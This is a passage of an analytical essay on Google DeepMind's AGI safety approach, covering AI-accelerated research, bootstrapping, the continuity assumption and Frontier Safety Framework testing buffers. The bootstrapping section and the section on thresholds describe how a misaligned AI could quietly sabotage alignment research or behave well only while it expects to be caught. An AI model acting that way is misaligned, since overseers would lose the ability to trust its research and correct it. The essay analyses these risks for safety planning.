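Shah and colleagues expect the transition to AI-accelerated research to be a period of elevated risk, with important decisions made quickly by human standards. People would need efficient ways to check research they did not do themselves. For this, Shah and colleagues rely on amplified oversight, supported by interpretability and stress tests in which one team tries to show that an assumption behind a safety method is false.

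If AI research never accelerates, these preparations will have wasted little effort. Tools that help safety researchers work faster are useful at any pace, and the researchers will have more time to find where the tools fail. Wrongly expecting no acceleration would be a worse mistake, because a safety team cannot build and test an automated research process in a few weeks.

### Do both kinds of research gain equally?

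DeepMind's response to faster AI research works only if AI speeds up safety research about as much as capabilities research. Shah and colleagues expect "roughly similar rates" for the foreseeable future because the two fields share many tasks, such as programming experiments, building datasets and training reward models. They make no prediction for the longer term. If AI turns out to speed up capabilities research more, they would invest more in applying AI to safety, but they leave the details to future work.

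The argument from shared tasks is sound but incomplete, because the tasks AI cannot help with may limit how much each field speeds up. Suppose that AI does some tasks ten times as fast and cannot help with the rest. If it can help with 80 percent of capabilities research but only 40 percent of safety research, capabilities research becomes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.6 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but they show how two fields could share a great deal of work and still speed up by different amounts.

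METR's 2026 tests give some reason to expect such a gap. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is central to safety research, and much of alignment theory consists of arguments that no computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration, clear in programming and mathematics, may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

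Capabilities researchers can check their results more easily than safety researchers can. If a new training method raises scores on a wide range of tests, that is good evidence that it works. But a model that behaves well in every safety test may do so only because it is being tested.

Extra AI labour may still help safety research more than capabilities research, because many safety experiments use small models and a shortage of chips may hold them back less than it holds back the search for better training methods. Some safety work is also easy to score, such as testing whether attacks get past a monitor. The evaluation problem affects capabilities research too, since a developer who cannot judge strategic advice cannot easily train a model to give better advice. But capabilities could keep advancing in programming and mathematics while safety research was held up by questions whose answers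 are harder to grade.

Speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research would not solve everything either. If both became ten times as fast, safety researchers would get as much done between model generations as they do now, but the managers, regulators and outside experts who act on their findings would not think any faster. Developers could make up for this only by slowing down at important points, or by giving safety a larger share of their automated researchers' time than it has had of their human researchers' time.

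### Why bootstrapping needs an aligned system

Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to make human researchers obsolete before anyone builds superintelligence. After that, their plan relies on bootstrapping, in which each aligned generation of AI helps align the next.

The second line of defence cannot replace alignment here. A monitor can look for recognisable signs of severe harm, such as an attempt to copy the system's own weights, but bad research has no such signs. Suppose a misaligned system has to compare ten ways of training its successor. It could run every experiment honestly but give the most promising method slightly unsuitable settings, then recommend another. It would not have broken any rules or opened any forbidden files. A reviewer might need to repeat the whole study to notice, and would probably blame the result on bad luck.

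Sabotage by an AI system is easier to spot in capabilities research than in alignment research. If the system quietly weakens a training method, the next model will do worse on its tests, but if it weakens an alignment method, the next model may pass all its tests and still be misaligned. A misaligned system could therefore do excellent work on capabilities and poor work on safety. This would undermine the premise that AI speeds up both at similar rates, and measurements of productivity might not reveal the problem.

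Alignment research also needs someone who looks for flaws in their own results and reports doubts without being asked, and monitors cannot enforce that.

With bootstrapping, people have to align only the first system that is better than they are at alignment research, and confirm that they have succeeded, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. That first system would be only moderately more capable than its overseers, and Shah and colleagues expect amplified oversight to work in that range. But an error at this step could pass to every later generation, so the evidence that the first system is aligned has to be stronger than it would be for an ordinary product.

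### The dispute over "alignment homework"

Critics often say that AI companies have the same safety plan, getting AI to do their alignment homework. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, denies that this is Google DeepMind's plan, although the paper's forecast about who will do most of the cognitive labour seems to confirm that it is.

Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. A research team with more work than it can handle recruits more people, preferably people more capable than its leader. That carries risks, for instance that a new employee's work only looks good because the leader is bad at judging it. In this comparison, the team's plan is still the research that the new people will do, rather than the decision to hire them.

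The paper largely treats automated research as secondary. Its long section on misalignment covers methods such as debate and monitoring, while automated research comes up mainly in a separate section on background assumptions. The introduction contrasts the approach with OpenAI's 2022 plan and presents automation as a way to accelerate alignment research "rather than as the primary aim". The summary adds that developers could adapt the approach to building an AI safety researcher, though that was not its main purpose.

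Critics have used the hiring comparison to argue against Shah. In one version, the new employee arrives as ten thousand identical copies who think fifty times as fast as everyone else. If some of them join the department that chooses future employees, one bad decision can spread through the whole organisation before the founders notice. Shah replies that the head of a very large company is already in a fairly similar position, and that human employees also mislead their managers and tell them what they want to hear. Shah would be much more optimistic about automated alignment research if these were its only problems.

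A better objection is that AI will end up doing the safety research, whatever the original plan was, unless today's methods work for systems of any capability or people keep helping to invent new ones as AI research accelerates. Shah thinks amplified oversight and interpretability in particular could go a long way. For problems those methods can't solve, Shah's personal approach is to forecast capabilities and risks some distance ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. In December 2025, Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that researchers can already make step-by-step progress on the underlying problems, including overseeing superhuman systems.

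Shah is right that the paper offers a research programme rather than a decision to hand the problem over. But the hiring comparison depends on a manager who can tell good work from bad, and this would be hardest in a fast feedback loop. Acceleration would also leave less time for forecasting and repeating. Although the paper's forecast is not its plan, the plan has to work if the forecast comes true. People would then need to be able to check alignment research that they could not have done themselves, and experiments with debate have so far tested this only across small gaps in ability.

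## The assumption that progress is roughly continuous

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" as computation, research effort and data increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs, however quickly the inputs grow. A safety team can then plan for what the next few generations of models might do and leave more distant capabilities for later. This reduces the preparation a developer needs, whereas the assumptions about superhuman ability, early arrival and accelerating research add to it.

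### How much suddenness the plan tolerates

Shah and colleagues do not need progress to be perfectly predictable. They accept sudden improvements within three limits:

- **Not too large.** A model must not go from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in a single step. A moderately large jump carries some risk, but the severe harms in the paper require complex plans, and a complex plan fails if the model is unreliable at any part of it.
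- **Not too frequent.** A developer can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but could not afford to work that way all the time.
- **Not too general.** If a model suddenly improves at one narrow skill, its other skills will probably still limit what it can do in the real world.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" gives no figures for the frequency or generality of jumps in capability. Its discussion of the evidence suggests a rough standard for their size, describing the most worrying case as a model that goes from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one round of scaling.

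*Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post about disagreements in AI safety, distinguishes a true jump in capability from progress so fast that it only looks like a jump from a distance. Fast but continuous progress still produces intermediate systems that researchers can learn from. Several readers replied that if progress is fast enough, researchers have no time to learn anything. Shah and colleagues address this in a footnote by counting a drastic enough acceleration relative to inputs as a jump. Their assumption therefore depends on how much capability a developer gets from a modest increase in inputs.

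### A leap on the calendar

Suppose AI systems do in one year the research that would take a company's human researchers ten years. Capability would then rise ten times as fast when plotted against calendar time, but at the usual rate when plotted against research effort.

The growth model that Shah and colleagues use for accelerating research shows this exactly. Let E be all the research effort so far, so that E grows by I in each unit of time. With λ = 1, the speed of improvement is dA/dt = θ × I × A^(1 − β). Dividing by I gives the improvement per unit of effort:

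dA/dE = θ × A^(1 − β)

If the software starts at efficiency A₀, the solution is

A = (A₀^β + βθE)^(1/β)

Once total effort E is large, doubling it multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/β), or 2^r, however quickly the effort arrives. At r = 1.2, that is a factor of about 2.3. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort accumulates faster and faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Efficiency then grows explosively when plotted against time, but follows a gentle curve when plotted against total effort.

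Shah and colleagues acknowledge a significant chance that AI with expert-level research skills would cause a large jump in AI capabilities relative to calendar time.

### Crowded fields and the historical record

The first of DeepMind's four reasons for this assumption is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on the same thing. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year and employ thousands of researchers, who divide the work into many smaller problems. If every part has to work, as when an AI agent needs both good memory and good planning, a breakthrough in one part leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and it varies less, relative to its size, than each contribution does. For example, if 100 independent teams make yearly contributions that each vary by as much as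 their average, the total varies by only about 10 percent (1 ÷ √100). Real teams share ideas and chips, so the total would vary more.

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, checked this idea against history. Grace and colleagues searched for cases of extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve, and expressed each jump in years of earlier progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year, a sudden rise of 150 units would be a jump of 150 years. They found several jumps of more than a century. But because they had searched for extreme cases and found only a few, Grace concluded that a discontinuity in AI was fairly unlikely. Grace was also unconvinced, though not decisively, by arguments that AI differs from other technologies in this respect.

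Searching for striking discontinuities is a poor way to measure how common they are, and other people have estimated higher rates. One informal survey of about fifty technologies found that twelve of them, or 24 percent, had a plausible big discontinuity in their history. Its examples include powered flight, nuclear weapons, cheap aluminium and the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA.

Some of these examples are doubtful. The survey lists the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, but when that transistor appeared in 1959, the amount of computation a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate. Few people were working on flight before the Wright brothers, whereas AI has attracted heavy investment for years. The 24 percent figure is the chance of a big jump at any point in a technology's history. Assuming a constant rate over a hundred years, the chance in any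 given five years is about 1.4 percent.

That last figure is too reassuring, because AI is progressing unusually quickly. If five years of AI research now cover as much ground as fifty years in an older industry, the comparable chance is about 13 percent, which a developer would not want to ignore.

### How well researchers can predict broad scores

Shah and colleagues draw their second line of support from AI itself, citing several studies of broad benchmarks. These benchmarks combine many kinds of task, so they come closer to measuring general capability.

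Owen (2024) predicted language models' scores on two such benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, from the results of models trained with a tenth of the computation. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. That is not very precise, since a developer who expected 50 percent might get 70. But a model that guesses on a test with four options per question scores 25 percent, so an error of 20 points is less than a third of the 65 points it would have to gain to reach 90 percent.

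Gadre and colleagues (2024) did much better, predicting a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point with a twentieth of the computation the model needed. Averages are easier to predict than their parts because a surprisingly good result on one task can cancel a surprisingly bad one on another. Owen found that performance on individual tasks was often unpredictable even when the overall score was predictable.

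Ruan and colleagues (2024) looked for common factors behind the scores of many model families on eight benchmarks. Three factors explained the scores well, and the most important one, which resembles general competence, rose smoothly as computation increased over five orders of magnitude.

These studies show that test scores improve fairly continuously, which doesn't necessarily mean that general intelligence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the relationship between the two unclear. It also notes that models often reach near-perfect scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. Once that happens, the test can no longer register a jump in ability.

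### Sudden gains on single tasks

Many papers report emergent abilities, which small models lack, large models have, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. The third argument for continuity is that the gains in these abilities are rarely dramatic and may partly result from how researchers measure them.

On most of these tasks, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for cases where a model went from chance to above 90 percent and found only a few. In the two they describe, GPT-3 made this jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made it on Hindsight Neglect, a test from a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse. In this test, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out.

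Both leaps came after training computation grew roughly tenfold or more. If computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and a model trained halfway through that period might have scored in between. Sparse data can make a smooth curve look like a step. Ruan and colleagues re-examined several abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent and found that they could predict these abilities accurately.

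Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) give another explanation. Most of the apparent emergence in BIG-Bench occurred on tasks scored by multiple choice or by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, and that a model gets each token right independently with the same probability. The chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the power of ten:

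| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As the model's per-token accuracy rises from 80 to 95 percent, its exact-match score rises from about 11 to 60 percent, but the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, the trends became smoother and easier to predict.

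### When the abrupt measure is the one that matters

Shah and colleagues concede that finding a measure on which progress looks smooth may not support their case, because people often care about the measure on which it looks abrupt. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit is still wrong, even if every other digit is correct. They add that researchers may be choosing the smooth measure only after the abrupt one has surprised them.

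The table applies equally to dangerous work. If a cyberattack has ten steps and a model completes each with probability 0.8, the attack succeeds about one time in nine. At 0.95, it succeeds more often than not. Smooth growth in the model's skill at each step would not reduce the harm to victims. A safety team could still use the success rate at each step as a warning if it knew the ten steps in advance and could test them separately.

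Testers can also see a gain coming by letting a model try many times. With an accuracy of 0.5 on each token, the model in the table produces a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing no success is 91 percent after 100 attempts and about 5 percent after 3,000. But testers need a quick way to recognise success, which they have for a short calculation but not for a plan to deceive a company's staff, for example. Shah and colleagues agree that better metrics are not yet a complete solution, since tasks such as writing working code have no obvious smooth measure.

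Most academic studies are also limited because they change only the size of the model, while in practice people also find better ways to use existing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. The report says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

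Improvements of this kind may be the hardest evidence to reconcile with the 2025 assumption, because they require hardly any new input. In 2024, changes to prompts and tools raised one cybersecurity score up to twentyfold. A company adopts a new technique deliberately, so its staff can test the effects first. Shah and colleagues worry more about a technique that outsiders discover and can use with ordinary access to a model. Millions of users could then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

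### Trend breaks in 2025 and 2026

Their evidence ends in early 2025. Since then, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the period a good test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale, so researchers can compare models that were not evaluated on the same tests. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The study found that this trend may have changed, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

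Epoch AI's capability index provides similar evidence, with gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. This is faster progress without a sudden jump. But the gap would widen by 8 points each year, which is 16 months of progress at the slower rate.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that recent progress follows two S-shaped curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. It estimates that growth from basic models was fastest in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and that growth from reasoning would be fastest in June 2026. Progress would then slow unless someone found another breakthrough on the same scale. METR's results from November 2026 show no such slowdown. The curves were also fitted to a small number of models.

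The idea of stacked curves is still useful for thinking about continuity. If progress depends on a series of breakthroughs, the total looks smooth only as long as each one is modest and the next comes before the last one levels off. Reasoning was a large breakthrough by the standards of the field, but its gains still took more than a year to arrive, across several generations of models.

The best recent candidate for an actual jump is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

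Seven months is small compared with the century-long jumps in the historical search. If effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 each year, it grows by a factor of about 4 in seven months (11 to the power of 7/12). Epoch AI also plots its trend against calendar time. Outsiders do not know how much computation and research went into Mythos, so it might have been exactly on trend relative to those inputs.

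The jump was also narrow, but that is less reassuring when the skill is a dangerous one. Under the third limit, a narrow jump should be tolerable because an attacker who can exploit flaws still has to find some. The need to find flaws did not offer much protection, because attackers can use published flaws that many organisations have not yet repaired, and by late 2026 AI systems had found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux alone.

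Scores rose further in mathematics, where the best FrontierMath result went from 40 to 94 percent in nine months. At the usual pace, effective compute would have grown about sixfold in that time. There have been gains of this size within a year before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites earlier one-year rises of 48.9 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. Companies released several models in each period, so none of these figures shows a jump in a single step.

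Todd's forecast of only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong. The 2025 approach assumes that progress will be both smooth and predictable. The evidence since then supports smoothness much better than predictability, and a safety team that plans by extrapolating trends needs both.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes six years in which capability improved predictably with computation and data, and argues that institutions can plan for a trend this steady. It adds that abilities absent from one generation of models have appeared in the next. The steady trend would therefore be less reassuring to someone who has to defend against a particular ability than to someone who funds AI research in general.

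### Insights from a neglected corner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, has long expected progress to be abrupt. In 2008 he named five reasons:

- **Cascades**, in which one advance makes another possible, which leads to a third.
- **Cycles**, in which the same step repeats, as when a company spends its profits from AI on chips for better AI.
- **Insight**, in which a single idea solves many problems at once.
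- **Recursion**, in which an AI system improves the process that improves it.
- **Unknown unknowns**, or whatever nobody has thought of.

Shah and colleagues expect all five to matter. They reply that cycles and recursion speed up progress over calendar time by increasing the inputs, so progress remains continuous relative to those inputs. This is a fair answer for those two, but it does not work for insight, which by definition gives a researcher more output from the same effort. For insight, they have to rely on the argument that crowded fields leave few great insights to find.

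Christiano and Yudkowsky tested that argument in a 2021 discussion, with comments from Rohin Shah, on EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It scored about 2.8 times as high as the previous best. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view of gradual progress outright. He also said that a ratio of scores means little, and that the comparison should be how many more frames the older program would have needed to do as well. One estimate was about four times as many.

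Christiano was not very surprised. He guessed that the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next and then fourfold again, and said few people had been working on learning these games from so little data. He accepted that his view depends on the last steps to world-changing AI happening in mainstream work with more investment than language models had in 2021. If someone achieved a major application of AI through a clever insight in an uncrowded field, he would consider that a serious challenge to it. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive advance might well come from such a field, because people neglect promising lines of research all the time.

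Events since 2021 favour Christiano. The large gains came from language models and reasoning, at the richest companies and in the most crowded part of the field. But his argument is hard to test fairly, because so much depends on how one defines a field. In 2021, many people worked on deep reinforcement learning, but few worked on learning Atari games in two hours. After any surprise, someone can define the field more narrowly and say that hardly anybody was working in it. Christiano's view rules out the kind of event that Steven Byrnes predicts, in which a new brain-like algorithm overtakes language models after little further research.

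### Smooth capability and abrupt behaviour

The fourth argument for this assumption is that specific stories about future jumps do not hold up. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing of these. For example, a model might need a certain level of coherence in its reasoning, and many new abilities might appear together once it reaches that level.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of the steps in a long task. If it notices and corrects 90 percent of its mistakes, it completes about 1,000 steps on average before making one it doesn't correct, and if it corrects 99 percent, it completes about 10,000. Improving this one skill by nine percentage points would turn an assistant that needs checking every day into one that can work alone for weeks.

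Shah and colleagues answer with the example of step-by-step reasoning. This method beats ordinary prompting only in models above a certain size, but its own results, averaged over many tasks, improve smoothly with size. Shah and colleagues also point out that other technologies have thresholds too, yet they rarely advance in jumps.

In *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), Mowshowitz expects thresholds to matter a great deal. Even if capability grows smoothly, its effects may not, because a strategy that achieves nothing when it narrowly fails may achieve everything once a small gain in capability makes it work. A small gain could also reverse the behaviour of a misaligned AI system, which might cooperate while it expects to be caught misbehaving and stop once it expects to succeed.

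None of the four supports addresses this, because they all concern capability. Rohin Shah acknowledged the difficulty on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. Speaking for himself, he said that AI systems will at some point become powerful enough to take over, and that safety techniques have to keep working past that point, even against a system that waits until then to act. He still expects researchers to see many of the underlying problems in advance.

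### The dispute over the size of a jump

Mowshowitz agrees with most of the 2025 assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell". He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were fairly discontinuous, at least from the outside, and expects larger jumps once AI systems do much of the research. He also asks when jumps would be too large, too frequent or too general, and how much the plan depends on the answer.

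One of the paper's authors replied in a comment under the essay that the GPT jumps fall well within what the paper means by continuity, and that the approach should cope with larger ones. A new release can look like a leap to users even though the developer watched the model improve gradually. The author added that they could be wrong about discontinuous jumps.

The figures support this limited reply. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so GPT-4 used roughly 65 times as much computation. At fourfold growth a year, an increase that large takes about three years. The actual time between the two models was close to that, so GPT-4 was not early relative to its inputs.

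But the reply makes it more important to know how large a jump the assumption allows. Shah and colleagues clearly rule out only a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human work obsolete. If the GPT jumps are well within the limit, the limit could be almost anywhere between them and that step. A single step from a good programming assistant to a system that can run a whole research department would be larger than any of the GPT jumps but much smaller than the one ruled out, and a safety team would want to know whether the plan could handle it.

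Developers' earlier access to models also offers limited reassurance, because they see gradual improvement only if they test the unfinished model often enough and on the right tasks. Everyone else, including the people who defend hospitals and banks against attacks, sees all the improvement at once when the finished model is released.

### Whether the assumption is too easy to satisfy

Counting automated research as an input could make approximate continuity true in almost any future. If a company's AI systems went from human level to superintelligence in a month, a defender of the assumption could still call that progress continuous because millions of automated researchers did the work. In the growth model, time drops out of the equation at every value of r, so no intelligence explosion could count as a jump.

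This result depends on the unit of effort. The model measures the research effort of AI systems as c × A, so better software counts as more effort by definition. If it instead measured effort by the total computing power spent on research, effort would grow at a constant rate for a fixed stock of chips, as calendar time does. The explosion would then reappear on the chart, and the same events would count as discontinuous.

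Readers of *Continuity Assumptions* similarly argued that people who expect abrupt progress usually accept that someone could fit a smooth curve to it afterwards, but doubt that anyone can pick the right curve beforehand. Shah and colleagues use continuity to justify extrapolating trends, so they need a curve that developers can plot in advance from inputs they can measure. Developers can measure computation and data, but nobody yet has a standard way to count the research effort of AI systems whose quality changes from month to month.

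The assumption would still be false if a small team found an idea in a week that took ordinary models far beyond human ability, or if a new prompting technique did the same. It rules out jumps from a sudden insight, while the assumption about accelerating research covers the fast feedback loop.

There is also a practical reason to count automated research as an input. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do safety research too, in which case a jump in capability that is sudden in calendar time would be much closer to the trend when measured against the labour spent preparing for it. This measure is reasonable if AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research, but METR's tests suggest that it may not. Capability could therefore improve smoothly relative to total research effort while safety research falls behind.

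## How testing in stages and postponing risks depend on continuity

Shah and colleagues conclude from continuity that a developer can test its safety measures on each generation of models and correct them before the next. They also conclude that it only has to prepare for systems that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", rather than for arbitrarily capable ones. Both conclusions require dangerous abilities to develop slowly enough for someone to notice them in advance.

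### Four steps and how a jump defeats them

The plan has four steps, and each can fail if a capability arrives between two tests:

1. Developers forecast when a model will reach a dangerous level of capability and schedule their work on protections to match. If the capability comes early, the protections are unfinished, or nobody has started on them.
2. They test models at intervals. After a jump, people go on using a model, at least inside the company, because of a test result that no longer holds.
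3. They build protections and try to break them, after the first warning but before the model becomes dangerous. A jump removes the time between the two.
4. They release the model in stages, so that a small group of users can reveal what the testers missed. This works when the early surprises are mild. If the model can already do severe harm, the first surprise may be the harm itself.

Each step can catch ordinary mistakes made in another. Testing can correct a forecast that predicted a capability would arrive later than it did, and a limited release can expose a weakness that testing missed. The steps offer much less protection against a jump in capabilities, because all four use the last generation of models as a guide to the next.

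### The sixfold margin

Google DeepMind applies this method through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities. The rules centre on critical capability levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a way Google can foresee, such as by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack.

Under the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use. The tests were meant to have a safety buffer of at least sixfold. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, objected that these were aims rather than commitments, and that the framework didn't tie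 any test result to a particular protection. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try the framework out before committing to it, and that the three-month rule was also meant to cover better prompts and tools that people develop after a model's release.

Testing after every sixfold increase in computation is reasonable if progress is as smooth as Shah and colleagues think. The rare leaps from guessing to above 90 percent accuracy came with roughly tenfold or larger increases in training computation, so a developer who tested that often would probably have tested at least one model partway through each leap.

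How long the interval lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow sixfold is

months = 12 × log 6 ÷ log g

The interval and the buffer also need to differ. Suppose that a model scores just below the warning level in one test, and that the next test comes after a sixfold increase. If the warning level is exactly sixfold below the critical level, the alarm goes off just as the model becomes dangerous, which leaves no time to prepare. To guarantee six months of preparation, the buffer has to cover another half-year of growth, which makes it 6 × √g:

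| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow sixfold | Buffer that leaves six months to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.3 months | 19 times |
| 20 times | 7.2 months | 27 times |
| 100 times | 4.7 months | 60 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 months | 190 times |

The top row is close to the recent trend, and the 20-fold row reflects higher estimates of progress in algorithms. The other two rows are less extreme than they may look. Growth of 100 times a year is only twice as fast as growth of 10 times a year, because it amounts to a tenfold increase every six months. Growth of 1,000 times a year is three times as fast, which is the top of the range that Davidson expects from full automation of AI research. If growth in effective compute at Anthropic had sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for the company's models, a sixfold margin there would last about five months.

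A margin in effective compute is therefore better for deciding when to test again than for ensuring there is time to respond. It works for scheduling tests however fast progress becomes, as long as developers can measure effective compute and capability rises smoothly with it. But building a safeguard, hiring outside testers and warning a government all take calendar time, and continuity does not guarantee how much of that the margin will provide.

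Even at the slowest growth in the table, where the margin is 9.3 months, a fairly modest surprise would use up most of it. A jump as large as Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead at exploiting software flaws would leave little more than two months.

### Alert thresholds in the current version

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published in April. It requires a full assessment before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, staff compare later versions with the last one they fully assessed, using evidence such as benchmark scores. The framework does not require a new assessment after a fixed increase in effective compute or a fixed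 number of months.

Each critical level now has an alert threshold below it, meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually add protections, but if the model still seems far away, Google may move the alert threshold instead. Google also says it may test more often, or adjust the thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer.

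Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels and two new "tracked" levels for significant harm that falls short of severe. One tracked level covers weaker help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Tracked levels make a jump in capability somewhat less dangerous, because a model has to pass another threshold before reaching a critical level.

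A flexible buffer is more sensible than a fixed one if growth speeds up, but outsiders can no longer check whether Google has kept to it. The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Someone at Google has to notice that the buffer has become too small, probably while the company is under pressure to release its next model.

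Google's release dates give a rough idea of the gaps between tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February 2026 and for its top-of-the-range successor, Gemini 4 Argon, to 13 October. Over that time, effective compute would grow about 4.4-fold if the annual rate were 10-fold, and almost 20-fold if it were 100-fold. Google released several smaller models in between and can also test unreleased ones, so the actual gap between tests was probably shorter.

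A sudden jump in capability would appear first inside the company. Google says it manages risk throughout development, but the assessment it requires for every new frontier model comes before external release, when its own researchers may already have been using the model for some time. That matters little for misuse by outsiders but a great deal if a misaligned system is helping to train its successor. The framework partly covers this case by requiring Google to reduce the risk from high-risk internal uses, as well as external ones, once a model reaches a critical level of capability in AI research.

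The levels for AI research also affect all the others. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can therefore confirm that a model has reached this level only after the time between tests has already begun to shrink. But Google can watch the pace of its own research continuously instead of waiting for a formal test.

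Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to the new model. It includes assessments against the critical and tracked levels, as well as tests by independent outside testers. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although some components were becoming automated with people still involved. If that is right, and Google's effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a sixfold margin still gives it roughly nine months.

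### What a staged release can reveal

Argon was also released in stages. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first offered the model to selected cybersecurity specialists through a programme called Fairwind. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Releasing a model to defenders first gives them time to repair such flaws before attackers have access to a similar model. Shah and colleagues call such measures "societal readiness".

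ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google therefore knew months before Argon's release that its models were approaching the critical level, which is how the system should work. But cybersecurity is an unusually favourable case, because a tester can often check whether an attack succeeds.

The first users in a limited release also find mainly what they look for. Security specialists will quickly learn how well a model attacks software, but they are unlikely to discover that it can talk people into harmful decisions over several weeks of conversation.

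One rule in the framework does not depend on continuity. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a critical level. Staff then assume the worst about the model's abilities and limit its use accordingly. This protects against sudden jumps in ability better than relying on the last test does, but a company could hardly offer a product to millions of people under such limits.

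### Why inability arguments depend on it most

Google's framework includes a general inability argument, a safety case based on what a model cannot do. If an assessment finds that a model has reached no tracked or critical level, Google accepts the risk of developing and releasing it because the model "should not possess the capabilities required".

A safety argument based on a model's inability to cause harm is more exposed to a jump in capabilities than one based on safeguards. If a model with strong safeguards suddenly becomes better at planning cyberattacks, a user still has to get past the monitors and the model's training to refuse. A developer who relies on inability may have no such safeguards, because the argument implies they aren't needed.

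Testers examine one version of a model, using the tools and prompts available at the time. The developer then applies the result to later versions until the next full test. This relies on continuity, because it assumes that the later versions cannot do much more than the tested one.

### An outside review

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined an argument of this kind. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published it in 2025 to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

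1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled people.
2. Tests on proxy tasks show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

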